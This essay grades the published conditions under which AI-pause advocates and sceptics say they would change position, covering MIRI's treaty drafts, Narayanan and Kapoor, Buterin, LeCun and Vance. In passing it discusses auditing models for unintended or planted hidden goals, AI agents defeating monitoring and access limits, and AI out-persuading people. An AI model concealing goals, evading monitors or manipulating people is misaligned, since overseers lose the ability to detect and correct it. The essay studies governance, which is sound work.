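Many advocates, including Miotti, reject triggers. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when an AI will develop dangerous abilities, and that the halt has to come before anyone trains such a system. Once one is trained, governments would have to control everyone able to run it, which would require far more intrusive inspections. Delay would also let chips spread and give governments time to build secret facilities.

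The strength of this objection depends on how many dangerous models the tests would miss. Suppose an advocate gives a 25% chance that the next model is dangerous, and the tests wrongly flag 5% of safe models. If the tests catch 60% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the advocate's estimate only to 12%. They would have to catch 85% to lower it to 5%. An advocate with a threshold of 5% could therefore accept a trigger if independent teams hid dangerous abilities in a set of models and the institutes identified at least 85% of those models. Researchers could run that trial before any treaty existed.

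The institutes would also need access to the models, which the British one was losing by autumn 2026. Because the treaty names the institutes, it partly meets the standard for independent observation. It only partly meets the standard for wording, because "too close" has no threshold, and the standard for timing, because governments would have to sign before the danger arrived. It meets the standard for equal treatment. Its supporters think the trigger could well come, and the limits would never begin if it didn't.

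Other proposals depend on what rivals do. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* advertised a March 2026 protest that asked each AI company to promise to stop if every other AI company agreed. This condition is easy to check, but the promise commits companies to little because one refusal releases everyone. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, prefers that one company stop first and resume training if the others don't follow. He doubts that companies would keep conditional promises, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. His plan has the same problem at the end of the pause, because the company has to judge whether any others have followed.

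In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international deal. He would resume development only if the talks fail and the Chinese Communist Party "seems determined to race to superintelligence come what may", and even then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

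Lifland says what he would do next, and his event could easily happen, so his condition meets the standard for equal treatment. It fails the standard for independent observation because it depends on whether a government "seems determined". Outsiders can see talks break down, but they can't see determination. The condition only partly meets the standards for wording and timing, because the talks have no deadline. They need one because Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and even SALT I took two and a half years. Lifland could replace "seems determined" with a Chinese refusal, by a fixed date, to admit inspectors to its largest data centres.

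### Lifting a ban and admitting it was never needed

All the exit conditions so far describe a world in which people have dealt with the danger or a pause has stopped working. An advocate could agree that one of them had been met and still believe the ban had saved everyone. A sceptic wants to know instead what would convince the advocate that there was never much danger.

An advocate can publish an excellent condition for lifting a ban without exposing the belief behind it to any test. Let H be the claim that superintelligence built with present methods would be catastrophic. The invention of much better methods could justify lifting a ban, but it would be little evidence of what the old methods would have done. Its likelihood ratio for H is therefore close to 1, and by Bayes' rule it should barely change the advocate's confidence in H.

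Evidence against H might be that auditors with full access find no goals that the developers didn't intend over three generations of increasingly capable models, using methods that have reliably found such goals when other teams planted them. This evidence would be hard to collect during a ban, because nobody would be allowed to train the models. Advocates who want a ban soon should therefore say now what would make them stop asking for one.

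None of the five proposals names such an observation. Under the conditional treaty, years without a trigger would suggest that limits had not yet been needed, but its supporters don't say how many such years would change their minds.

Lifland comes close to stating a condition in his disagreement with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who opposes a pause but writes that the company would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowing down, much longer than America's lead over China, so doing so probably requires an international deal. He doesn't think researchers are "just a year or two away" from knowing how to align superintelligence. If they were, the United States could slow down alone and his main reason for a deal would disappear. He doesn't present this as a condition for changing his mind, but he could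 make it one by saying what would show that a year or two was enough.

### Dean Ball's questions

Ball, who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI according to Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, questioned advocates in March 2026. Assuming that the United States and China had agreed to a pause, he asked what metric would end it, who would decide, and what would happen if only one country thought the metric had been met. The blog Marginal Revolution also relays his questions about enforcement. He asked whether the United States would need capital controls to stop investors from funding laboratories abroad, and whether it would have to revoke the passports of AI researchers and chip engineers. He also asked how advocates should deal with the fact that autocracies commonly use such measures, and whether the agreement really needs to cover every country able to host large data centres.

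Mowshowitz's *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* reports that David Abecassis of MIRI and Maxime Fournes of PauseAI replied in detail. Abecassis had already helped write MIRI's agreement, and MIRI's two drafts contain at least partial answers.

| Ball's question | Answer in MIRI's drafts | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| What metric? | Success in alignment research, consensus on methods, controls on misuse, a monitored project | How much of each, and what else leaders may add |
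| Who decides? | A council of 15 in the earlier draft, and at first the United States and China in the later one | What evidence the council has to consider |
| What if they disagree? | A majority can raise the training limits in the earlier draft. In a council of two, they would presumably stay | How long one country could hold out |
| Capital controls and passports? | Export controls on chips, and possible monitoring of researchers' jobs and whereabouts | Whether researchers could emigrate |
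| Does it have to be global? | Yes, or the next country would catch up, probably within a couple of years | How to bring in unwilling states without force |

Scher and colleagues concede that monitoring chips and researchers carries a risk of autocracy, because governments could abuse it. But they argue that the present course is worse, since it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. Ball could accept that comparison and still ask for an end date on the monitoring powers, because they would be safer if they were temporary.

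In his debate with Ball, four months before Ball published his list, Tegmark said that experts with no financial stake in an AI system should decide whether it is safe enough. The company would present them with a quantitative safety case, meaning a structured argument for the system's safety, supported by evidence. He compared this with nuclear power, where he said a company has to show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years.

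Ball objected that regulators check whether a plane's parts, such as turbine blades, meet technical standards, and don't ask anyone to prove that the plane won't crash. A general-purpose AI has no comparable list of parts. The arithmetic supports him, because showing by experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 years takes about 30,000 years of operation without one. Nuclear engineers instead calculate the risk from how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has such figures for superintelligence.

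Mowshowitz lists questions like Ball's among the stock arguments against a pause, in which critics treat supporters as unserious for not having worked out every aspect of one. He is right that an unfinished plan doesn't refute the case for a pause, but anyone asked to accept a ban is entitled to know how it would end.

### Can anyone write the test before the science exists?

Some defenders of the MIRI drafts say a detailed exit test would be make-believe, because alignment is a young science and whoever runs the agency in twenty years will know far more than anyone does today. They say the council can judge safety cases once developers produce credible ones. They also argue that a test written now might measure the wrong thing, and companies would then train their systems to pass it.

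Scher and colleagues give the best reason to believe this. Researchers can make mistakes with today's AI and try again because it can't take over, but they would have only one attempt with a system that could. Any test has to use the weaker systems, and nobody yet knows which results would carry over to the stronger one.

In 1714 the British Parliament wrote a test before anyone knew how to pass it, offering £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies. John Harrison's watch met that standard nearly fifty years later. Parliament could write the test because checking a ship's position on arrival is much easier than calculating it at sea. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) makes a similar distinction between safety progress, the ability to build more capable AI safely, and risk evaluation, the ability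 to measure the danger. An exit test needs risk evaluation, so it doesn't have to wait until somebody knows how to build a safe superintelligence.

The comparison fails at an important point, since a navigator who misses Jamaica can sail again, while a mistake with superintelligence might be permanent. The argument from missing science is therefore right about the final step, because nobody can now write a test that would show a superintelligence to be safe with the confidence Parliament had about a ship's position. But advocates could set tests for earlier steps. For instance, alignment researchers could publish predictions before each permitted training run of how the model will behave in situations they haven't tried. Five years of accurate predictions would make Scher and colleagues' "track record" something outsiders could check.

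The argument also leaves most of Ball's first question unanswered. Only the metric depends on future science. Governments can decide today who will judge, how large a majority is needed, when the judges will meet and what happens if they disagree. They should, because Harrison's watch passed its test and the commissioners still argued with him for years about whether it counted. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 didn't know which experiments were safe either, but they planned from the start how to decide.

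Advocates who argue that nobody can say what safety would look like should expect sceptics to reply that nobody can say what danger would look like, and to refuse to name an entry condition. The high stakes may justify a ban in the meantime, but they don't exempt advocates from naming their conditions if sceptics are expected to name theirs.

### One condition rewritten

The Statement on Superintelligence is the easiest of the five to improve, because people already know how to measure its two conditions. The numbers in the right-hand column are invented.

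| Part | The Statement | A rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | A panel of 30 scientists judges that a particular design has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of escaping human control, and the public agrees to its development |
| Threshold | "Broad" and "strong" | 24 of the 30 scientists, and 60% of adults polled in each of five named countries |
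| Date | None | The panel votes every two years. The ban lapses after ten years unless two-thirds of the member countries' parliaments renew it |
| Judge | Unnamed scientists | Ten panellists chosen by supporters of the ban, ten by opponents and ten by national science academies, who all publish their reasons |
| Resulting stance | None | The signatory will publicly support licensing that design |
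| Likelihood | None | The signatory gives this at least an 8% chance within ten years |

Neither camp could get a design approved alone, since 24 votes would require at least four panellists chosen by each side. The panel would have no direct evidence for the 1 in 10,000 figure. Its members would have to infer it from weaker systems and explain how, and some might reasonably refuse.

The signatories would lose a good deal. Much of the Statement's political force comes from the variety of people who agreed to it, and they could agree partly because it leaves so much unspecified. Fry could no longer sign, because he thinks no design could ever pass. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, who worry about workers, might not sign either, since a controllable superintelligence could still put everyone out of work.

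The lapse clause would be a bigger concession for advocates. If an advocate thinks that superintelligence without a ban carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, and that there is a 10% chance of parliaments letting the ban lapse through deadlock or neglect, the clause adds 2.5 percentage points of risk. Someone willing to accept a 5% risk might still agree to the clause in return for sceptics' votes, but it would take up half of that 5%. Advocates could reduce the added risk by having the limits relax in stages, with the largest training runs allowed last.

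A fixed panel could also be wrong, and companies would lobby over who sat on it. The present wording lets signatories reject a consensus they think somebody has bought. Under the rewritten version, they would have to accept the panel's vote or publicly explain why they had broken their word.

| Proposal | Specific wording | Independent observation | Resolution in time | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
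| Statement on Superintelligence | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| PauseAI | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| MIRI's drafts | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Met |
| Lifland | Partly met | Not met | Partly met | Met |
| The Statement, rewritten | Met | Met, if the panel exists | Met | Met |

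## Conditions published by sceptics of strong international limits

Sceptics publish fewer conditions than campaigners do, because nobody has to draft a text to leave things as they are. The four cases graded here are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (who write together), Vitalik Buterin, Yann LeCun and JD Vance. All of them have said in print that their view of AI, or their opposition to a limit, depends on something that might happen, and each case rests on a different reason. Sceptics who have published no such condition are left out, as silent advocates were, so these grades too are probably higher than sceptics as a whole deserve.

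Dean Ball is not in the table. His objections in the debate with Max Tegmark suggest conditions, such as a treaty that expires unless parliaments renew it, but that condition would be the reader's inference, and Ball could reject it.

### What would count as failure for Narayanan and Kapoor

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, made the fullest sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity, which took about forty years to raise factories' productivity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. Similarly, companies have to turn a new AI capability into a product, people have to start using it, and organisations have to change how they work. Benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, they argue, so this slow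 adoption leaves time for ordinary regulation. They reject "nonproliferation", their word for limiting who can obtain powerful AI.

Their clearest condition, in the joint essay in Asterisk, is that companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade of late 2025. If that happens, the normal-technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". The essay defines strong AGI as systems that learn, handle new situations, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

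Whether strong AGI arrives by the end of 2035 is a real test of the normal-technology view. The *AI 2027* forecasters thought strong AGI more likely than not within the decade. Suppose they put the probability at 60% and Narayanan and Kapoor put it at 2% (neither group gave these figures). Its arrival would then be 30 times as likely on the forecasters' view as on the normal-technology view, and its absence about 2.5 times as likely on the normal-technology view as on the forecasters'.

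The date is the most important part of Narayanan and Kapoor's condition, because they say their framework might survive a slower route to strong AGI. Williams (2026) observes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that each main claim of the superintelligence camp combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept much of the direction, including that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so their condition would test very little without a date.

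They don't say what they would do if it happened. They could decide that they had been wrong about the economy and still think a treaty unenforceable. They also don't say who would judge whether it had happened, and they have argued elsewhere that people won't necessarily know whether anyone has built AGI, even afterwards. Deployment makes this easier to judge, since strong AGI on sale would visibly affect wages and hiring. But they think that whether a system is AGI depends on its environment as well as the system itself, so people could still dispute whether a system that most hospitals refused to buy met the condition.

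The second condition is in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong and say this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that automates the research behind its own successors. They don't say how much more likely. Someone 95% sure of the thesis would drop to 94% if the likelihood ratio against it were 1.2, and to 86% if it were 3.

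A small ratio fits better with what they say elsewhere. In the body of the same guide, they argue that the argument survives self-improvement because the main limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. Narayanan, quoted by O'Reilly, did not expect self-improvement to be "an exception to these patterns". A person can consistently think that an event probably wouldn't refute a thesis and still be less sure of the thesis after it. But the concession is of little use until they say how much less sure they would be. The wording is also vague. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan himself noted that the term could cover anything from automated tuning to replacing the world's AI researchers.

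A third condition, in the original essay, is the only one about policy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to help defenders more than attackers, and that restricting them would be counterproductive "unless this offense-defense balance changes". In May 2026 they granted that AI might upset the balance again and put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, so they give such a change a fair chance. But the change would not have been enough to justify restrictions, because they also argued that restrictions would gain little time when models anyone can download are only months behind the best.

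| Condition | Specific wording | Independent observation | Resolution in time | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI deployed within a decade | Partly met: no resulting stance | Partly met: no judge | Partly met: too late on the advocates' dates | Partly met: no likelihood |
| Recursive self-improvement | Not met: covers very different events | Partly met: outside testers lack assured access | Partly met: no date | Partly met: no likelihood |
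| Attackers gain more than defenders | Partly met: no threshold or date | Partly met: no agreed measure | Partly met: no date | Partly met: a fair chance, but no answer on where they would draw the line |

When interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, they told the new sympathisers that the disappointment was a poor reason to agree with them. Likewise, they wrote, "a new breakthrough announced tomorrow" should not make anyone more sceptical of their views. They deserve credit for rejecting evidence in their favour, which few people in this dispute do. On their account, a better or worse model has a likelihood ratio close to 1. But recursive self-improvement would also be a breakthrough, and they say in the footnote that it does count as evidence. Presumably they mean to exclude only ordinary breakthroughs, in which case they need to say which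 breakthroughs are ordinary.

They call their thesis "almost tautological", meaning that the long chain from capability to social effect seems obvious to many readers. They add that the rival worldview seems just as obvious to the people who hold it. Because the thesis has a coherent rival, it must rule something out, so it is not an empty claim.

A claim this weak can't by itself justify their advice that governments reject nonproliferation. The rest of the support comes from a much stronger claim, that people can control advanced AI without aligning it and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". None of the three conditions tests that stronger claim directly, although anyone deciding about a treaty would most like to know what would change the sceptics' minds about it.

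### Their defence

Narayanan and Kapoor would say that their critics are asking for the wrong thing. They describe a worldview as a set of assumptions, vocabulary, epistemic tools and ways of reading evidence that support one another, so anyone who combines half of *AI 2027* with half of their essay risks incoherence. On this view, if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong, and disputing single claims misses the point.

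Lakatos would have agreed that scientists shouldn't drop a research programme over one bad result, but the view of AI as normal technology is less unified than its proponents suggest. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* states that the economic and safety arguments overlap little and that a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson did so in 2026, agreeing that AI would change the labour market slowly but rejecting the proponents' view of the risks. Each set of arguments can therefore have its own condition for changing one's mind. Expecting any failure of the view to be wholesale is also a reason to look harder for early signs, since there may be no small errors to learn from first.

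They also refuse to write scenarios. The *AI 2027* team often asks them what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look pretty much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think scenario forecasting is meaningful only within the other worldview. Their own worldview leaves much to the choices of people and institutions, and they call it as much a prescription as a prediction. They say that at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

 

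A person who expects slow change can reasonably offer a dull scenario, but a mind-change condition needs much less detail than a scenario. An engineer in 1780 who could not have imagined a computer could still have said that he would be wrong about slow change if steam engines replaced most farm workers within five years. Narayanan and Kapoor stated a similar condition about strong AGI, so their worldview evidently allows it.

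They might refuse to say how likely such an event is. They argue in the original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that estimates of AI risk have no foundation, because there is no class of similar past events, as insurers have for car accidents, and no exact model, as players have for poker. That is a fair criticism of precise estimates such as 23%. It is a weaker reason to give no range at all, especially since they describe their own forecast as the median outcome.

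Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, one that may really be zero and that research could clarify. The asteroid YR4 was a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and they knew which further measurements would settle the question. If misalignment is the same kind of question, Narayanan and Kapoor should be able to suggest comparable measurements for it.

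The best part of the defence is its argument about measurement. People disagree even about how fast AI is spreading today, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that each side seems to grow more certain as evidence comes in. They argue that unless measurement improves, effort spent on prediction is misdirected, because nobody can tell which predictions came true. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early-warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields.

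Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. STABL will regularly test whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, partly to get early warning of recursive self-improvement. In the first results, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers.

An outside judge would need tests like these, but few people on either side are building them. If both camps read the same adoption figures as support, better figures alone won't help. Someone has to write down beforehand what each result would mean, or both camps will be able to interpret STABL's next round in their own favour too.

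### Where would they draw the line?

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (May 2026) is Kapoor and Narayanan's newest case against strong limits. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm appears, burdens those who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government processes. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. A treaty that legislatures debated and ratified would avoid the third feature, but hardly the first two.

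Kapoor and Narayanan then ask supporters of such measures where they would stop. Would they restrict downloadable models, require approval for each release, or limit the movement of researchers between countries? If supporters can't say, Kapoor and Narayanan think it reasonable to expect the demands to keep escalating. It is a good question, and Ball asked advocates much the same one.

An advocate could equally ask sceptics how high the bar is, and argue that sceptics who can't specify it should be expected to keep raising it. Kapoor and Narayanan give only partial answers. They regard export controls on chips as modest and voluntary testing before release as low on the scale. The 2025 essay tells governments to be readier to change course "if the trajectory of AI changes", but doesn't specify what change would be enough.

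One sentence in the 2026 essay comes closer to an entry condition. It says policymakers can either invest heavily in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, or "be forced to take extraordinary actions". Investing in resilience could include screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals find flaws in their software. The essay complains that the federal government has done little of this. Read literally, it therefore predicts that governments will be driven towards the measures it opposes. The essay could turn this into an entry condition by specifying a level of resilience, a deadline, and the restriction that would be acceptable if the deadline were missed.

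Their main opponents are not much better on this point. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and his colleagues call recursive self-improvement "our key point of disagreement" and complain that it is a sideshow in the normal-technology essay. They expect it within 2 to 10 years of 2025, a forecast that could at least be proved wrong. But they also call their "entire corpus" their strongest response, so they, like the normal-technology team, are asking readers to judge a worldview as a whole.

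### Buterin, LeCun and Vance

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, favours speeding up technologies that protect people. In *Vitalik's new article*, a repost of his essay "d/acc: one year later", Buterin (2025) proposes starting with liability, so that people who use, deploy or develop AI pay for the harm it does. If he became convinced that this was too weak, he would support the means for a "soft pause", which would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week, but home computers would not be affected.

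Buterin describes the stance he would adopt more exactly than any other sceptic in this group, but his trigger is much vaguer. He mentions warning signs that near-superintelligent AI is starting to risk catastrophic damage, but he would decide for himself whether liability has proved too weak, so the trigger fails the standard for independent observation. He meets the standard for equal treatment, read the same way as for Lifland, because he plainly thinks the event could happen. Blockmedia's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Suggests Temporary Global Computing Resource Restriction* reports that he saw superintelligence as possible within five years.

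Once chips with the special component are in place, a pause would take about a week to impose, far less time than negotiating a treaty. But chips that companies bought earlier would keep running, so manufacturers have to start fitting the component years before anyone needs it. If Buterin waits until he is convinced, he will be too late by the advocates' timelines. He could fix this by supporting installation now and keeping his condition for using the component.

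Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks current methods are a long way from anything dangerous. In May 2024 he wrote on X that researchers needed the beginning of a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before urgently working out how to control AI much smarter than people.

LeCun's comparison with a cat is a joke with a serious point, since he believes that language models lack an animal's grasp of the physical world. But it doesn't work as a condition, because only he could say when a design hinted at the kind of intelligence he meant. GPT-4 had reportedly scored in the top tenth on a bar exam the year before, so he clearly didn't mean the kind that helps with exams. Acting at the design stage is a good idea, because a design comes before the system. However, he gave no date or likelihood, and his post was about the urgency of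 research into control, which is a much smaller step than a treaty.

In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the American government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans could then find themselves at the mercy of Chinese AI. The newspaper published a transcript of the conversation. A Chinese pause is a clear enough event, but Vance gave no date, no way of checking it and no promise about what he would do if it happened.

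### Risk and feasibility

LeCun's condition is about the danger from AI, and Vance's is about whether a limit would work. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 LessWrong post, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but still opposes slowing down, because America's adversaries would keep going. Its author would learn nothing new from another alarming laboratory result.

Many sceptics hold both objections, so meeting only one condition would not be enough to change their minds. With the same losses as before, 5 from a limit and 100 from a catastrophe, the reversal threshold is 25% if the treaty has a 20% chance of holding and about 5.6% if it has a 90% chance.

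| | Treaty has a 20% chance of holding | Treaty has a 90% chance of holding |
|---|---|---|
| Danger is 1% | Oppose | Oppose |
| Danger is 6% | Oppose | Support |

A sceptic in the top left could stay opposed after seeing the danger rise sixfold, then switch after seeing inspections work. If the sceptic had stated both conditions at the start, this would not be a change of standards, though it would look like one to an advocate who had supplied the evidence of danger.

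Kapoor and Narayanan's objections to enforcement are specific enough to turn into conditions. In the May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to get around. The techniques for building AI, by contrast, are well known, and rival states can catch up within months. They add in the original essay that monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. MIRI's drafts treat advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium, so one condition to check is whether anyone can train a leading model without a large, visible cluster of them.

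The argument about catching up is weaker against a treaty than against export controls, because it concerns rules that keep a capability from some people while others go on developing it. If everyone with large clusters stopped, rivals would have fewer new models to copy. The argument about falling costs would still apply, and a long halt would strengthen it.

To test compliance directly, the United States and China could each run a few undeclared data centres and let the other's inspectors look for them. A sceptic might promise to drop the objection about compliance if inspectors found nine out of ten within six months. Someone who cites doubts about China's compliance but would still refuse a treaty after that result has another reason, and stating it would save time.

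### The footnote rewritten

Of Narayanan and Kapoor's three conditions, the footnote about recursive self-improvement gets the lowest mark for wording, but STABL's tests make it the easiest to fix. The details on the right are invented.

| Part | The footnote | A rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Someone achieves recursive self-improvement | AI agents carry out open-ended AI research without human help |
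| Threshold | None | Reviewers who don't know who wrote the papers accept at least five out of ten, in two rounds running |
| Date | None | Both results appear before 1 July 2027 |
| Judge | None | STABL runs the tests, the AI Futures Project picks half the reviewers, and they publish all the papers and reviews |
| Resulting stance | The thesis is more likely to be wrong | Narayanan and Kapoor publicly support an immediate American and Chinese pause on the largest training runs, if each country admits the other's inspectors |
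| Likelihood | None | They give the result at least a 2% chance |

The inspection clause deals with feasibility, so a risk result alone doesn't bind sceptics to a treaty they think would fail. Suppose they put the danger at 1%, and think agents have a 50% chance of passing if AI is that dangerous and an 8% chance if it isn't. A pass would raise their estimate to 5.9%, just over a threshold of 5%, and a failure would lower it to about 0.5%. They would put the overall chance of a pass at 8.4%, well above the minimum.

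If the harm becomes irreversible from 2028, a verdict will help only if it comes by mid-2027 and governments have a draft ready. That would give STABL only about seven months to run two rounds. It could use only the models companies let it use, and companies may be keeping their most capable ones for internal use.

Narayanan and Kapoor might well refuse to sign. They could say that good papers don't remove the bottlenecks outside the laboratory, so the result would be nearly as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one. That position would be consistent, but it would mean they had conceded almost nothing in the footnote, and critics should then stop quoting it as a condition. Narayanan and Kapoor could offer a better condition about control, such as AI agents repeatedly defeating the monitoring and access limits that their safety argument depends on.

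### How the two camps compare

| Sceptic | Specific wording | Independent observation | Resolution in time | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor (strong AGI) | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Buterin | Partly met | Not met | Partly met | Met |
| LeCun | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Vance | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
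| The footnote, rewritten | Met | Met, if both teams agree to it | Met, if a treaty is already drafted | Met |

Leaving out the rewritten versions, the five advocates and four sceptics score as follows.

| Standard | Advocates | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Specific wording | 5 partly met | 3 partly met, 1 not met |
| Independent observation | 4 partly met, 1 not met | 2 partly met, 2 not met |
| Resolution in time | 5 partly met | 4 partly met |
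| Equal treatment | 2 met, 3 partly met | 1 met, 3 partly met |

The sceptics do slightly worse on the first two standards, almost entirely because of one post by LeCun. The comparison is also a little unfair, because it sets a social media post and an interview answer beside a treaty that MIRI's staff spent months drafting. These nine cases don't suggest that either camp is systematically weaker, and a hand-picked sample this small couldn't show it.

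Advocates and sceptics often get the same mark for different faults, though. Advocates say they would lift the ban, but none of the five says what would show that the danger had been small all along. Narayanan and Kapoor say what would show that they had been wrong about AI, but leave open whether they would then support any limit.

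## What people did when the named events arrived

Several events that people had written about in advance happened in 2025 and 2026, so anyone can now compare what those people wrote with what they did. Four cases concern AI's abilities. In the others, an AI company rewrote a promise to stop, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow down, and the chief executive of the company that rewrote its promise changed his public position.

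### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky called it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance, over three decades, as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Mowshowitz (2026) reprints his reasoning in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is too weak for a bomb, although the same process might soon produce something stronger.

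The observation was very clear. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed all 17 million lines with several checking programs. The proof was also a surprise. The Metaculus forecast stood at 2035 just before the announcement and had been in the 2040s in July, although Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters there don't keep their numbers up to date. Claude, asked about a 40-day window, had given a 0.05% chance and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

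But nobody seems to have said beforehand what they would do if AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) links to a December 2024 post showing that Yudkowsky had named the hypothesis as a dangerous threshold. He already wanted an international halt, though, so the proof could only confirm his stance. None of the nine sets of published conditions graded earlier mentions a mathematical discovery. For the proof to test anyone's position, a sceptic would have had to write something like "If AI proves the Riemann hypothesis before 2030, I'll support a treaty."

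Beliefs did change. Within a week, a betting market's odds that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%, which Mowshowitz thought was an overreaction. (P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve.) But the traders were betting on how fast AI would progress, not on whether it is dangerous.

Snider thinks people should keep the two questions apart. He accepts that the proof brings very powerful AI closer, but disagrees with those, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who took it as a bad sign for safety. In his view, AI became superhuman at research before it could act freely in the world, and that order is lucky. He adds that there has been no "sharp left turn", a feared moment when a model's abilities carry over to new situations but its good behaviour doesn't. On this account, the proof was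 about as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one.

That may be right about the probability of harm, but it leaves out timing. A sceptic who puts the danger at 1% can keep that figure, but one who opposed a treaty only because dangerous AI was decades away now has much less reason to oppose one. Any negotiators also have less time than they thought.

The two camps even agree on why AI succeeded at mathematics so early. In his July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Arvind Narayanan said that AI is much better at tasks whose results people can verify, and a Lean proof is about as verifiable as a result can be. Yudkowsky says nearly the same. They disagree about whether AI research is such a task. Narayanan thinks self-improvement could soon make models much faster and more efficient, since both are easy to measure, but he calls creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable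 task". So the proof does little to settle their disagreement. A better test would be whether an AI can make large gains in research whose answers can't be scored automatically.

Some people responded by changing the standard. Less than a week after the news, a fellow researcher told the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström that AI can't be creative, because no AI has ever come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) calls this moving the goalposts. He points out that a mathematical question takes years to earn such prestige, while AI has done independent research-level mathematics for less than one year. The new standard is clearly poor, but nobody can show that the goalposts moved unless his colleague had earlier said that a proof would be enough. Häggström had put his own view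 on record in September 2025, when he said in a videotaped seminar that he would bet on AI rather than a human to settle the hypothesis.

### Persuasion and forecasting

In April 2025, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that there are few tasks at which AI will race past people as it did at chess. As examples, they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. People could test both predictions within a few years.

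Fourteen months later, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reported that AI had out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These opponents were trained, and a nearly threefold difference is clearly meaningful.

Whether the prediction failed depends on the phrase "against their own self-interest". A donor gives up money but may be glad to have done so, unlike someone who sends their savings to a fraudster, and someone who loses an argument gives up nothing. On a strict reading, the study tested a different skill, and a proper test would involve talking people into harming themselves, which no ethics board would allow. On a looser reading, the donations count, so Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong. They could have avoided the problem by naming a feasible experiment.

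Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting is no easier to judge. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. This refutes the prediction only if AI wins by a "meaningful" margin, and Narayanan and Kapoor did not say how large that margin would have to be.

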